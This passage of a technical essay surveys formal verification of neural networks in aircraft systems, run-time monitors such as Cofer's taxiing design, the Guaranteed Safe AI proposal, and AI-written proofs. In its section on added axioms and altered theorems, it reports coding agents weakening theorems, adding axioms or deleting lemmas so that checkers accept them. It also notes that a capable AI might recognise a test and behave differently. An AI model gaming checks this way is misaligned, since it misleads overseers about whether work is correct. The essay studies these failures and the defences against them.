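The second precondition was a specification that covers every case, and the ten properties are far from one. Property 3, for example, applies only to distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, narrow ranges of angles and the highest fifth of the speeds. Together these ranges cover about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space. The property is more valuable than this fraction suggests, because head-on encounters matter more than most, but it leaves nearly all of the input space unspecified. Property 7 is an exception, since it covers all inputs of the one network it concerns.

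The table could serve as a complete specification, at least for the situations it lists. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with it. The networks agreed with the table 92 to 99 percent of the time where its advice is "clear", but only 57 to 70 percent of the time where it advises a turn. The networks may have learned from an earlier version of the table, which could explain part of the disagreement. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used list about 450 million situations in total, while the one that Julian and colleagues describe lists 120 million.

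A network that differs from the table can perform slightly better. In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues' final networks had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for their table. The networks' outputs change smoothly between the situations listed in the table, while the table jumps from one to the next.

Boniol and colleagues also tested the ten properties on the tables and report that four of them fail for some previous advisories. They ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the truth. The question is fair, but the four failures are weaker evidence of a conflict than they seem. Properties 5 and 7 fail only after previous advisories for which Katz and colleagues never stated them. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which Boniol and colleagues' version of the tables doesn't store, and the paper doesn't explain how it translated these two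 properties. Property 8 holds for the table, which confirms that the network introduced the failure Reluplex found.

### Doing without the network

Boniol and colleagues' main result is a way to compress the tables without any error. They give each situation a 30-bit number and store the advisories as binary decision diagrams, which symbolic model checking uses to represent sets of states. The five diagrams together take up about 12 megabytes, a tenth of the limit that led Julian and colleagues to use networks. On four small embedded computers, a diagram took 3 to 7 microseconds on average to give an advisory, while a network took 72 to 514 microseconds. Boniol and colleagues compared the generated C code with every entry in the tables.

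This meets both preconditions for encounters with a single intruder. With several intruders, ACAS Xu has to combine the scores, which the diagrams do not contain. Ordinary decision trees can store approximate scores, but Julian and colleagues found that trees of up to 100 megabytes gave the wrong advisory in over 6 percent of situations, compared with 2 percent for their first network.

Another option is to keep the network but store its weights as small integers, so that the verifier can reason about the exact arithmetic the chip performs. This removes the rounding mismatch but makes verification harder in theory. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that verifying such networks against specifications about individual bits is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder than NP-complete.

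### Without a reference table

The ACAS Xu table exists because its inputs are physical quantities. From the distances, angles and speeds, the designers could calculate the consequences of each turn. The press's camera supplies only pixel values, for which no such calculation exists, so nobody would know how to fill in a table of images. The table would also be too large to store, since there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible color images of even 32 by 32 pixels.

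Specifications for image networks therefore usually start from a single image that a person has labeled and require the same answer for all images close to it. They don't cover a hand in a gray glove unless somebody has labeled a nearly identical picture. For the image generators in the competition, the reference is instead a second network, which estimates the distance to the vehicle in the generated picture. The verifier checks that this estimate matches the requested distance, so the proof still succeeds if both networks make the same mistake.

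Certified training makes the local requirements easier to prove by including the bounds in the training itself, so that the network learns to keep them tight. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. One network classified 83.5 percent of the unaltered test images correctly, and provably still classified 66.0 percent of the test images correctly when every pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For another network, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 percent and 35.5 percent, so the guarantee against larger changes came with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

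Language has no natural equivalent of a small change in a pixel. One of the competition's benchmarks concerns filters for chatbots, such as one that recognizes when a user asks whether the chatbot is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list. To get a specification, the benchmark's designers reworded a sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists and required the network to give the same answer everywhere inside it. The box contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, and another rewording of the same sentence can fall outside it. The proof covers only the small network, not the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

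## TaxiNet and proof about the monitor around a network

If engineers can't prove anything useful about an image network, they can instead prove that something simpler around it keeps the machine safe. The best documented attempt concerns TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways.

### Why nobody can specify TaxiNet in pixels

TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline in meters and its angle to the centerline in degrees. A controller steers the aircraft based on these estimates, and the aircraft's new position determines the next image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a version with 24 layers. It takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels, which gives it 216,000 input values, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network.

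The requirement that TaxiNet's estimate be within a meter of the aircraft's true position is easy to state but hard to prove, because the true position isn't one of the network's inputs. A proof would need a formula that connects pixels to positions, and one position can produce countless images, depending on the light, the weather and the state of the camera. Anyone who had such a formula could use it instead of the network, as with the hands in the press.

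Boeing's requirements for the whole aircraft, as given by Păsăreanu and colleagues, concern its position and heading, not pixels. The aircraft must never stray more than 8 meters from the centerline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

### The monitors and the fallback

Run-time assurance can meet such requirements with an unproved controller. *Evaluation of Verification Approaches Applied to a Nonlinear Control System* (Gross, 2016) describes a decision module that monitors the system and switches to a recovery controller when the system leaves a permitted range. Engineers can prove the recovery controller correct by conventional means.

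The repaired press controller already contains a simple version of this idea. Suppose a network N decides from a camera image when to lower the ram, but the guard sensor G can still block it:

drive = N(image) ∧ G.

The property "drive → G" holds for every N, however badly trained. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives this as the main attraction of such architectures, because some safety claims about the system need not depend on the learned model being correct.

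Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a design for taxiing that his team at Collins Aerospace built under Assured Autonomy, a program of the US military research agency DARPA. Aviation software has to do what its requirements say and nothing else. Engineers can't trace any part of a trained network to a requirement, so the team tried to make the surrounding system rule out harmful surprises. It uses four monitors:

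| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the GPS velocity to track the distance from the centerline | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When the other two are unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To help resume normal taxiing after an intervention |

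A selector picks the most reliable position estimate, and a contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now.

An invented example shows why SLOW is useful. An aircraft veers off at an angle of 10 degrees, takes one second to react and brakes at 2 m/s². At 10 m/s, it rolls another 35 meters and drifts 6.1 meters sideways. At 5 m/s, it rolls 11.25 meters and drifts 2.0 meters. If the monitor's estimate can be off by 1 meter, the monitor has to command HALT at 0.9 meters from the centerline at the higher speed, but only at 5.0 meters at the lower speed. Slowing down early gives the network time to recover and avoids unnecessary stops.

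### What Cofer's team proved and tested

The team described the components and their connections in AADL, a language for modeling system architectures. Each component has a contract, as the C functions do in Sandia's Q Framework, and the AGREE tool checks that the contracts are compatible. The team also generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both components are correct.

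Tests of the complete system used deliberately bad networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These were individual demonstrations on an experimental platform, so they don't establish a failure rate.

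The proofs hold only if the position estimates are accurate enough. The inertial monitor's estimate gets worse with time. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured sideways acceleration produces a position error of 8 meters after 40 seconds, which is the whole permitted distance. Like TaxiNet, the vision monitor uses camera images, so glare might cause errors in both.

Cofer himself asks whether engineers can define monitors that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for GPS. It is less clear that they can for the vision monitor, because there would be little reason to use a network if conventional edge detection worked in all conditions.

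### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues wanted to know how often TaxiNet's mistakes would lead the aircraft into danger. They sorted positions into five groups and headings into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled images, and counted how often it put an image into each group. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
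|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They then replaced the camera and the network with a component that gives random estimates at these rates. This component and simple models of the controller and the aircraft form a small state machine with probabilities on its transitions. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can calculate the chance that the state machine ever reaches an unsafe state. The calculation took less than 0.1 seconds for a run of 30 steps, because the size of the state machine doesn't depend on the size of the network.

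The risk over the first two steps can be calculated by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centerline and points straight ahead has a 27 percent chance of turning right because of a wrong estimate, which leaves it right of the line and pointing right. It then has a 3.7 percent chance of turning right again because of another wrong estimate, which the model counts as exceeding 35 degrees. The corresponding path to the left adds almost nothing, so the total risk is about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1.0 percent. The risk is this high partly because the model is so coarse that two wrong turns in a row are enough to exceed 35 degrees.

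Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check on TaxiNet's internal values. It rejects images that produce patterns associated with errors of more than 1 meter or 5 degrees. The system then takes another image, but gives up after a fixed number of rejections in a row. About 82 percent of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those rose from 70 to 76 percent. By the same hand calculation, the two-step risk falls to about 0.4 percent, excluding runs in which the system gives up.

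### What the probabilities can support

Such an analysis is useful for comparing designs. It shows that the check helps, and that mistakes about a right-hand heading matter more than those about a left-hand one. It can also estimate the risk on a particular taxiway if the test images are representative and conditions stay the same. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions.

Both can easily fail. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate counts for bright and dark scenes. When the aircraft was centered and straight, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and gave the same wrong heading for 44. In the dark, it classified 499 correctly and made the same mistake 621 times. An average over both conditions would overstate this error rate in bright scenes and understate it in dark ones.

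The model also draws an independent error at every step, whereas successive camera images are nearly identical. If 17.9 percent of images fail the check independently, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.6 percent. If fog causes the failures, the second and third images will probably fail too, and the probability could be close to 17.9 percent. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

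A mistake may still be possible even if its entry in the table is zero. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but a true error rate of 1 in 700 would still produce no errors in that many images 5 percent of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for limited data, but they left out transitions they had never observed. The calculation also took over two hours for anything longer than four steps. They write that TaxiNet doesn't confuse the left side of the centerline with the right, but their appendix lists eight images on which it did.

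Even if the model checker's arithmetic is exact, its inputs are test results, so a result like this can't support a limit of one in a billion.

*Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* derives conditions on the network's outputs that would guarantee safety for a similar taxiing system, without relying on error rates. A monitor can check these conditions during operation. The guarantee is no longer probabilistic, but the system needs a safe fallback for when a check fails.

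### When a monitor works

A monitor can protect a system only if trusted signals reveal the danger early enough for a safe action to prevent it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports F-16 flight tests in which this condition was easy to meet because the aircraft directly measures altitude, acceleration and location. The software enforced limits on these quantities by slightly changing the pilot's commands when necessary. It supervised a human pilot in the tests, but the method is also meant for AI operators.

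A monitor can sometimes use an untrusted signal if engineers know how wrong the signal can be. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a simulated aircraft in which an attacker alters the camera images by a limited amount. Without protection, the aircraft left the runway. The GUARDIAN filter calculated a set of states the aircraft could be in and corrected the steering accordingly, which took about 0.03 seconds of each 0.1-second control cycle. The protection depends on the attacker staying within the assumed limit.

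Monitors suit taxiing because stopping the aircraft is usually safe, although Cofer's team still wanted to avoid needless stops on the runway. Just after touchdown, however, stopping the automation is unsafe. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, studies a hypothetical system for this phase. Three cameras feed three networks, which estimate the same two numbers as TaxiNet. The report rates both misleading steering data and the loss of steering data as catastrophic.

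This makes an input filter risky. The filter is meant to block images unlike the training data, but a blocked image produces no output, and losing output from all three networks is itself a catastrophic failure. The design also raises an alarm if all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row, but not if they all make the same mistake, because then they agree. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that without other information, it is usually impossible to tell during operation whether the output for a new image is correct.

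Networks that examine sensor data for signs of a missile attack are harder still to monitor. A monitor that suppresses a warning may hide a real attack, while letting a doubtful warning through may prompt a response to an attack that isn't happening. If a trusted signal could settle the question, the network would be unnecessary. A monitor can still report a broken sensor or unusual data, but passing the decision to people helps only if they have enough time and some independent evidence. The same applies to a network that assesses another country's intentions, where there isn't even a physical limit to monitor.

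### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. In the TaxiNet analysis, the world model would be the model of the aircraft with its error rates, the specification would be the limits of 8 meters and 35 degrees, and the verifier would be PRISM.

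The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computation. World models can range from a trained simulator that nobody understands, which is inadequate according to the paper, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

The argument for the proposal is that testing is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable AI might also recognize a test and behave differently. Epifanovskaya has the same worry about malware in weapon flight tests. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a coauthor of the proposal, argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

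### Can anyone specify the world?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that using a world model still leaves someone to show that the model matches reality. He would rather analyze specific threats directly. He also considers networks with billions of parameters far too large for verification tools. His main example is an earlier proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA does, so nobody could write the necessary model.

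Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. One of their answers is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37 percent. Reducing the risk to one in a billion over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in a trillion. The formula is correct, but someone has to justify the value of ε, and testing can't justify one that small.

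They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. Their third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit, which is an advantage if people can check them.

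People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a whole set of possible human behaviors instead of predicting one. The press proofs do this by allowing the operator to push the buttons in any order, which works because the guard blocks the ram whatever the operator does. If the model of a chatbot's users allowed them to do anything after reading an answer, no chatbot could be proved safe. A useful model would have to exclude some reactions, and someone would have to justify excluding them.

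A proponent's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, says the approach is for AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would produce a model of psychology that safely covers every case. This is the central problem for general-purpose assistants, but the objection is much weaker for a power grid controller whose outputs are voltages.

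Another objection in the comments, that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, seems wrong because a guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows. A monitor can check whether it still does.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The largest public test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a program Dalrymple founded at the British research agency ARIA. The program originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the program was dropping the part meant to develop specialized AI. General models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

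In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for that work to verification tools. She considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where the system to be verified is mostly software. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall. The choice is sensible, but it avoids the critics' main objection, because a firewall's specification is about data packets and not human welfare.

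*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is a research agenda for world models that an AI would learn from experience and that tools could still analyze formally. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe. For example, a model of taxiing could predict motion correctly on almost every day and still mispredict how the aircraft moves on ice. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates.

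As a possible later target for physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller that are certified together. This design closely resembles Cofer's. She expects AI to do much of the proving, so people would mainly check the specifications and assumptions.

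## AI systems that write proofs about code

An AI system can also help before a device is built, by writing ordinary code and a proof that the code is correct. For the press, a language model might write the controller's C program, but the finished press would contain no learned component. Engineers could check the program as they would check one written by a person, without having to define a hand in terms of pixels.

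### Proposals and checks

In the usual method, a language model receives a specification with gaps for the code and the proof, and fills them in. A checker such as Lean or Coq then accepts the result or returns an error message, which the model uses for its next attempt.

For example, a model might first propose the press invariant (the counter is 0 in Press), which induction could not prove. After the checker rejected it, the model could try the stronger claim that the counter is 0 in every mode except Wait.

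The wrong guess wasted some computing time but did no other harm. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, sum this up as "trust is free": the difficulty lies in finding a proof, never in deciding whether to believe one. Even an unreliable model can therefore be useful. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

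1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

Machine-checking an AI's proofs relies on the checker and the theorem statement being right, and a flaw in either becomes more dangerous as the AI makes more attempts. If each wrong attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the checker, 1,000 wrong attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false proof that passes. A person who writes a few proofs a month might never run into the same flaw.

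### Scores since 2025

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and asked nine models to write programs with proofs. In Dafny and Verus, automatic solvers do most of the proving once the model has supplied the right invariants. In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself. For most tasks, each model had five attempts:

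| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The Lean tasks were the hardest in 2025, but scores on them have since risen sharply. In an MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of them with newer models. He also tried a better loop, in which the model could reason before answering, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library.

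| Model | Loop | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Original | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Original, without reasoning | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Improved, 10 model calls | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Improved, 50 model calls | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Improved, 50 model calls | 57.0% |

The better loop accounts for much of the gain, but the smaller model's score shows that the model matters too. The number of calls allowed also affects the result. On the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, GPT-5.4 had solved 20 after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50, so a test limited to 20 calls would have badly understated its ability.

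CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, also tests whether a model can write the specification. The model turns an English description into a formal specification, proves it equivalent to a hidden reference, writes the program and proves the program correct. In the original 2025 evaluation, no system completed all four steps for more than one of the 161 problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that general-purpose coding agents completed them for as many as 59. It also reports that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. On the problems with sound specifications, the best agent succeeded up to 96 percent of the time.

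Proving a given program correct has become cheap. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo-Prover, which selects one of three steps for each open goal: trying a free automatic method, having a model write a proof, or first looking for a helpful lemma. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it produced proofs for all 161 CLEVER problems for about $100, or 62 cents each. Many of those proofs are about the wrong property, unless somebody had corrected the CLEVER specifications before the run.

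On a third benchmark, CoCo-Prover proved 285 of the first 300 conditions for $116, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The benchmark consists of proof conditions that tools generated from C and Why3 programs. This result is more relevant to Sandia because Frama-C generates the same kind of condition in Sandia's Q Framework, where an analyst has to step in if the automatic solvers fail.

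### Whole programs

Most benchmark tasks involve a single function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 43 real software projects, which average 17 functions and 63 specifications each. An agent gets credit for a project only if it proves every specification. The best agent solved 27 projects when it had to write both the code and the proofs. Ten of the others went unsolved by every agent in every version of the test.

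The agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of building lemmas that several proofs could share. They could choose their own algorithms, which helped on easier projects because a simple program is easier to prove correct. On harder projects, changing the code often broke proofs elsewhere in the project.

CoCo-Prover tracks which proofs depend on which lemmas. When the code was already written, it solved 26 of the projects with Gemini-3.5-Flash, while an ordinary coding agent with the same model solved three. This kind of organization helps some models, but others may not need it, since Ye and colleagues' best agent did about as well without it on the version that includes writing the code. In Yao's thesis, a search that explored several partial proofs solved 67.8 percent of the tasks, while the plain loop solved 95.0 percent.

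### Proofs about large existing systems

The largest of these experiments used Iris, a Coq library for proving concurrent programs correct. Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas but kept the statements. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proved all of them again in about 380 hours of model time, without help from an expert. It proved 79 percent on the first attempt, and no lemma needed more than 28 retries or 4.7 hours.

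The same system proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries and 318 about regular languages. An earlier system had proved only about one in eight of the regular-language lemmas.

Since the original proofs are public, Claude may have seen them during training. Kan and colleagues say its proofs differ from the originals, except for trivial ones. They also had it prove 72 lemmas from the unfinished Lean version of Iris. These lemmas had no Lean proofs, though similar ones had been proved in Coq. From this evidence, I think memorization is the smaller concern.

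A bigger limitation is that people had already divided the theory into 4,257 lemmas and worked out the right statement for each. Finding such intermediate statements is often the hardest part of a proof about a new program.

Results for seL4 are more modest. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on explanations of existing seL4 proof steps and tested it on 660 theorems held back from training. It proved 51.7 percent of them. The best earlier result was 27.1 percent, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. With 7 billion parameters, the model is small enough to run on an organization's own computers.

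*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes an seL4 theorem that general-purpose models failed to prove even after several rounds of error messages. Its solution combines a specially trained model with fixed rules that repair faulty proof steps. Kan and colleagues used a much more capable model than Zhang and colleagues did, so the gap between their success rates doesn't show that seL4 is harder than Iris.

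*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents moved CompCert from Coq to Lean in six weeks. The agents had a finished compiler and proof to translate, which is easier than developing them from scratch.

### The length of a theorem

In the experiments by Kan and colleagues, Claude reliably wrote single proofs of more than 200 lines, and a large proof consists of many such pieces. Proof length is therefore unlikely to stop AI from verifying a small controller.

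The theorem statement is a different matter. In mathematics, a short statement can need a very long proof. Bursuc and colleagues mention Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line:

if n is a whole number greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers.

Mathematicians have known what the Riemann hypothesis means since 1859, and it can be stated in one line of Lean. If a proof were written in Lean, anyone who trusts Lean and its definition of ζ could check that line and ignore the proof, even if it were millions of lines long.

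The theorem statement for a program is an engineering document. *Protecting Safety-critical Software Intensive Systems From Malicious Action* (Hatcliff, Robby and Belt, 2025) uses the example of an infant incubator from a US aviation handbook. The incubator's description fills a 26-page appendix and leads to about 36 requirements for individual software components. If each requirement independently had a 1 percent chance of being formalized wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 30 percent. A prover wouldn't detect a mistake that left the theorem provable.

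### A sort that returns an empty list

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order:

output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever i < j.

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof takes one line, and any sound checker will accept it. The engineer could add requirements one at a time, but useless programs can satisfy several of them together:

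| Requirement added | A wrong program that still passes | Its output for 3, 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| Same length as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every output value occurs in the input | Repeat the first value | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Every input value occurs in the output | Sort without duplicates, then repeat the largest value | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
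| Every value occurs equally often in both | None | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

The first and last requirements together are enough, since they allow only one output for each input. A program that meets them could still take an hour to sort ten numbers, because the specification doesn't limit running time.

An AI system that stops at the first program the checker accepts might well return an empty list when asked to sort one, which a human programmer would know is wrong. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations. In Dafny, the models responded to weak specifications with trivial programs, which were correct under the benchmark's rules. Specifications for AI-written code therefore need to be stricter than those for people, who fill in some of the gaps with common sense.

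A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. Sosso and colleagues point out that such a specification can pass CLEVER's equivalence test vacuously. Any two specifications that no program satisfies are logically equivalent, even if one is about sorting and the other about train timetables. Vero lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible or that the reference program is wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

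### Added axioms and altered theorems

A coding agent that can edit the whole file can pass the checker without proving the original theorem. Yao, Holzer and colleagues report that on hard problems, ordinary coding agents often weakened the theorem or added an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. For example, an agent could add the axiom that the press never drives with the guard open, and then prove safety in one line. An agent can also delete a difficult lemma, and the rest of the file may still pass.

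Ye and colleagues guard against this by copying only the parts that an agent may change into a fresh version of the project. They reject any proof that depends on an axiom outside an approved list. They also check for subtler tricks, such as using a Lean feature that makes the compiled program run a different function from the one in the proof. The press could then run a different controller from the one covered by its valid proof. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in the next, turning the specification in between into a comment, but no model did this.

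These precautions don't help if the checker itself has a bug. The IronFleet tool, for example, had one that made it report success after its prover had crashed. One defense is to run the finished proof through a second, independently written checker. This is usually practical because checking a proof takes far less work than finding it.

### Proofs that nobody can maintain

AI-written proofs can be long and fragile. Kan and colleagues compare a human expert's proof of a small fact with Claude's. The expert handled all the routine cases with one command. Claude's first version handled them one by one in a fixed order, so adding or rearranging a case later would break it. A second agent then rewrote the proof while Coq checked each new version, and the result was about as short as the expert's.

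Readable proofs may matter less if AI can update them after each change, as agents have already done for one kernel. But a weapon can stay in service for 30 years, and its engineers would need a suitable model and compatible tools for all that time. They would also have to interpret failures. If an AI system can't prove that a modified controller is safe, the modification may have introduced a bug, or the system may have failed to find a proof that exists. A counterexample would confirm the bug, but if the system only runs out of time, the engineers won't know which happened.

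### DARPA and the weapon laboratories

Repairing proofs after a change is one of the main aims of PROVERS, a program that DARPA (2023) announced in March 2023. The program also aims to help ordinary software engineers design systems that are easy to prove correct. According to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*, PROVERS builds on an earlier project, PEARLS, which demonstrated how machine learning could help write and maintain proofs.

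Hatcliff and colleagues belong to one of the PROVERS teams. In their method, engineers attach formal requirements to a model of the whole system. A tool called HAMR translates these into contracts for each component's Rust code, and Verus checks the code against them. HAMR also generates random tests from the same contracts and configures seL4 to keep the components apart. The team is using this method on an experimental version of the software for a Collins Aerospace drone platform. Their 2025 talk doesn't describe any AI-written proofs, but Bursuc and colleagues gave language models tasks with this kind of Verus contract.

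The weapon laboratories have mostly published plans. In a 2021 Sandia position paper, *AI based Formal Specification for Scientific Security*, Evans, Pollard and colleagues proposed using AI to find security problems and other errors in existing scientific software. In 2023, Morris Wright and colleagues listed research that would help with nuclear weapons, including tools that automatically learn a model of an old program, which could speed up the "forensic" recovery of specifications. They also suggested using machine learning to make a verified compiler produce faster code without losing its guarantee.

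That December, staff from Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore met in Santa Fe to discuss formal verification. *The First Tri-Lab Workshop on Formal Verification*, by Pollard, Aytac and colleagues, lists AI for formal methods among the research gaps they identified there. None of these publications reports a pilot in which AI wrote proofs about weapon code.

Sandia's most obvious use for AI would be in its Coq method for firmware, because AI could write the proofs that the Q team had no time for. AI would help less with the first step of Q, turning a Word document into a state machine, because a person would still have to check that the state machine matches the document's meaning.

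Secrecy is another obstacle, because Sandia presumably can't send classified code to a commercial model over the internet. It would need a model that runs on its own computers. Kan and colleagues tested one candidate, the openly available Kimi K2.6, on 40 lemmas with short proofs. It proved all of them, as Claude did, but took about seven times as long. On other lemmas, it often failed when the proof needed more than about fifty lines.
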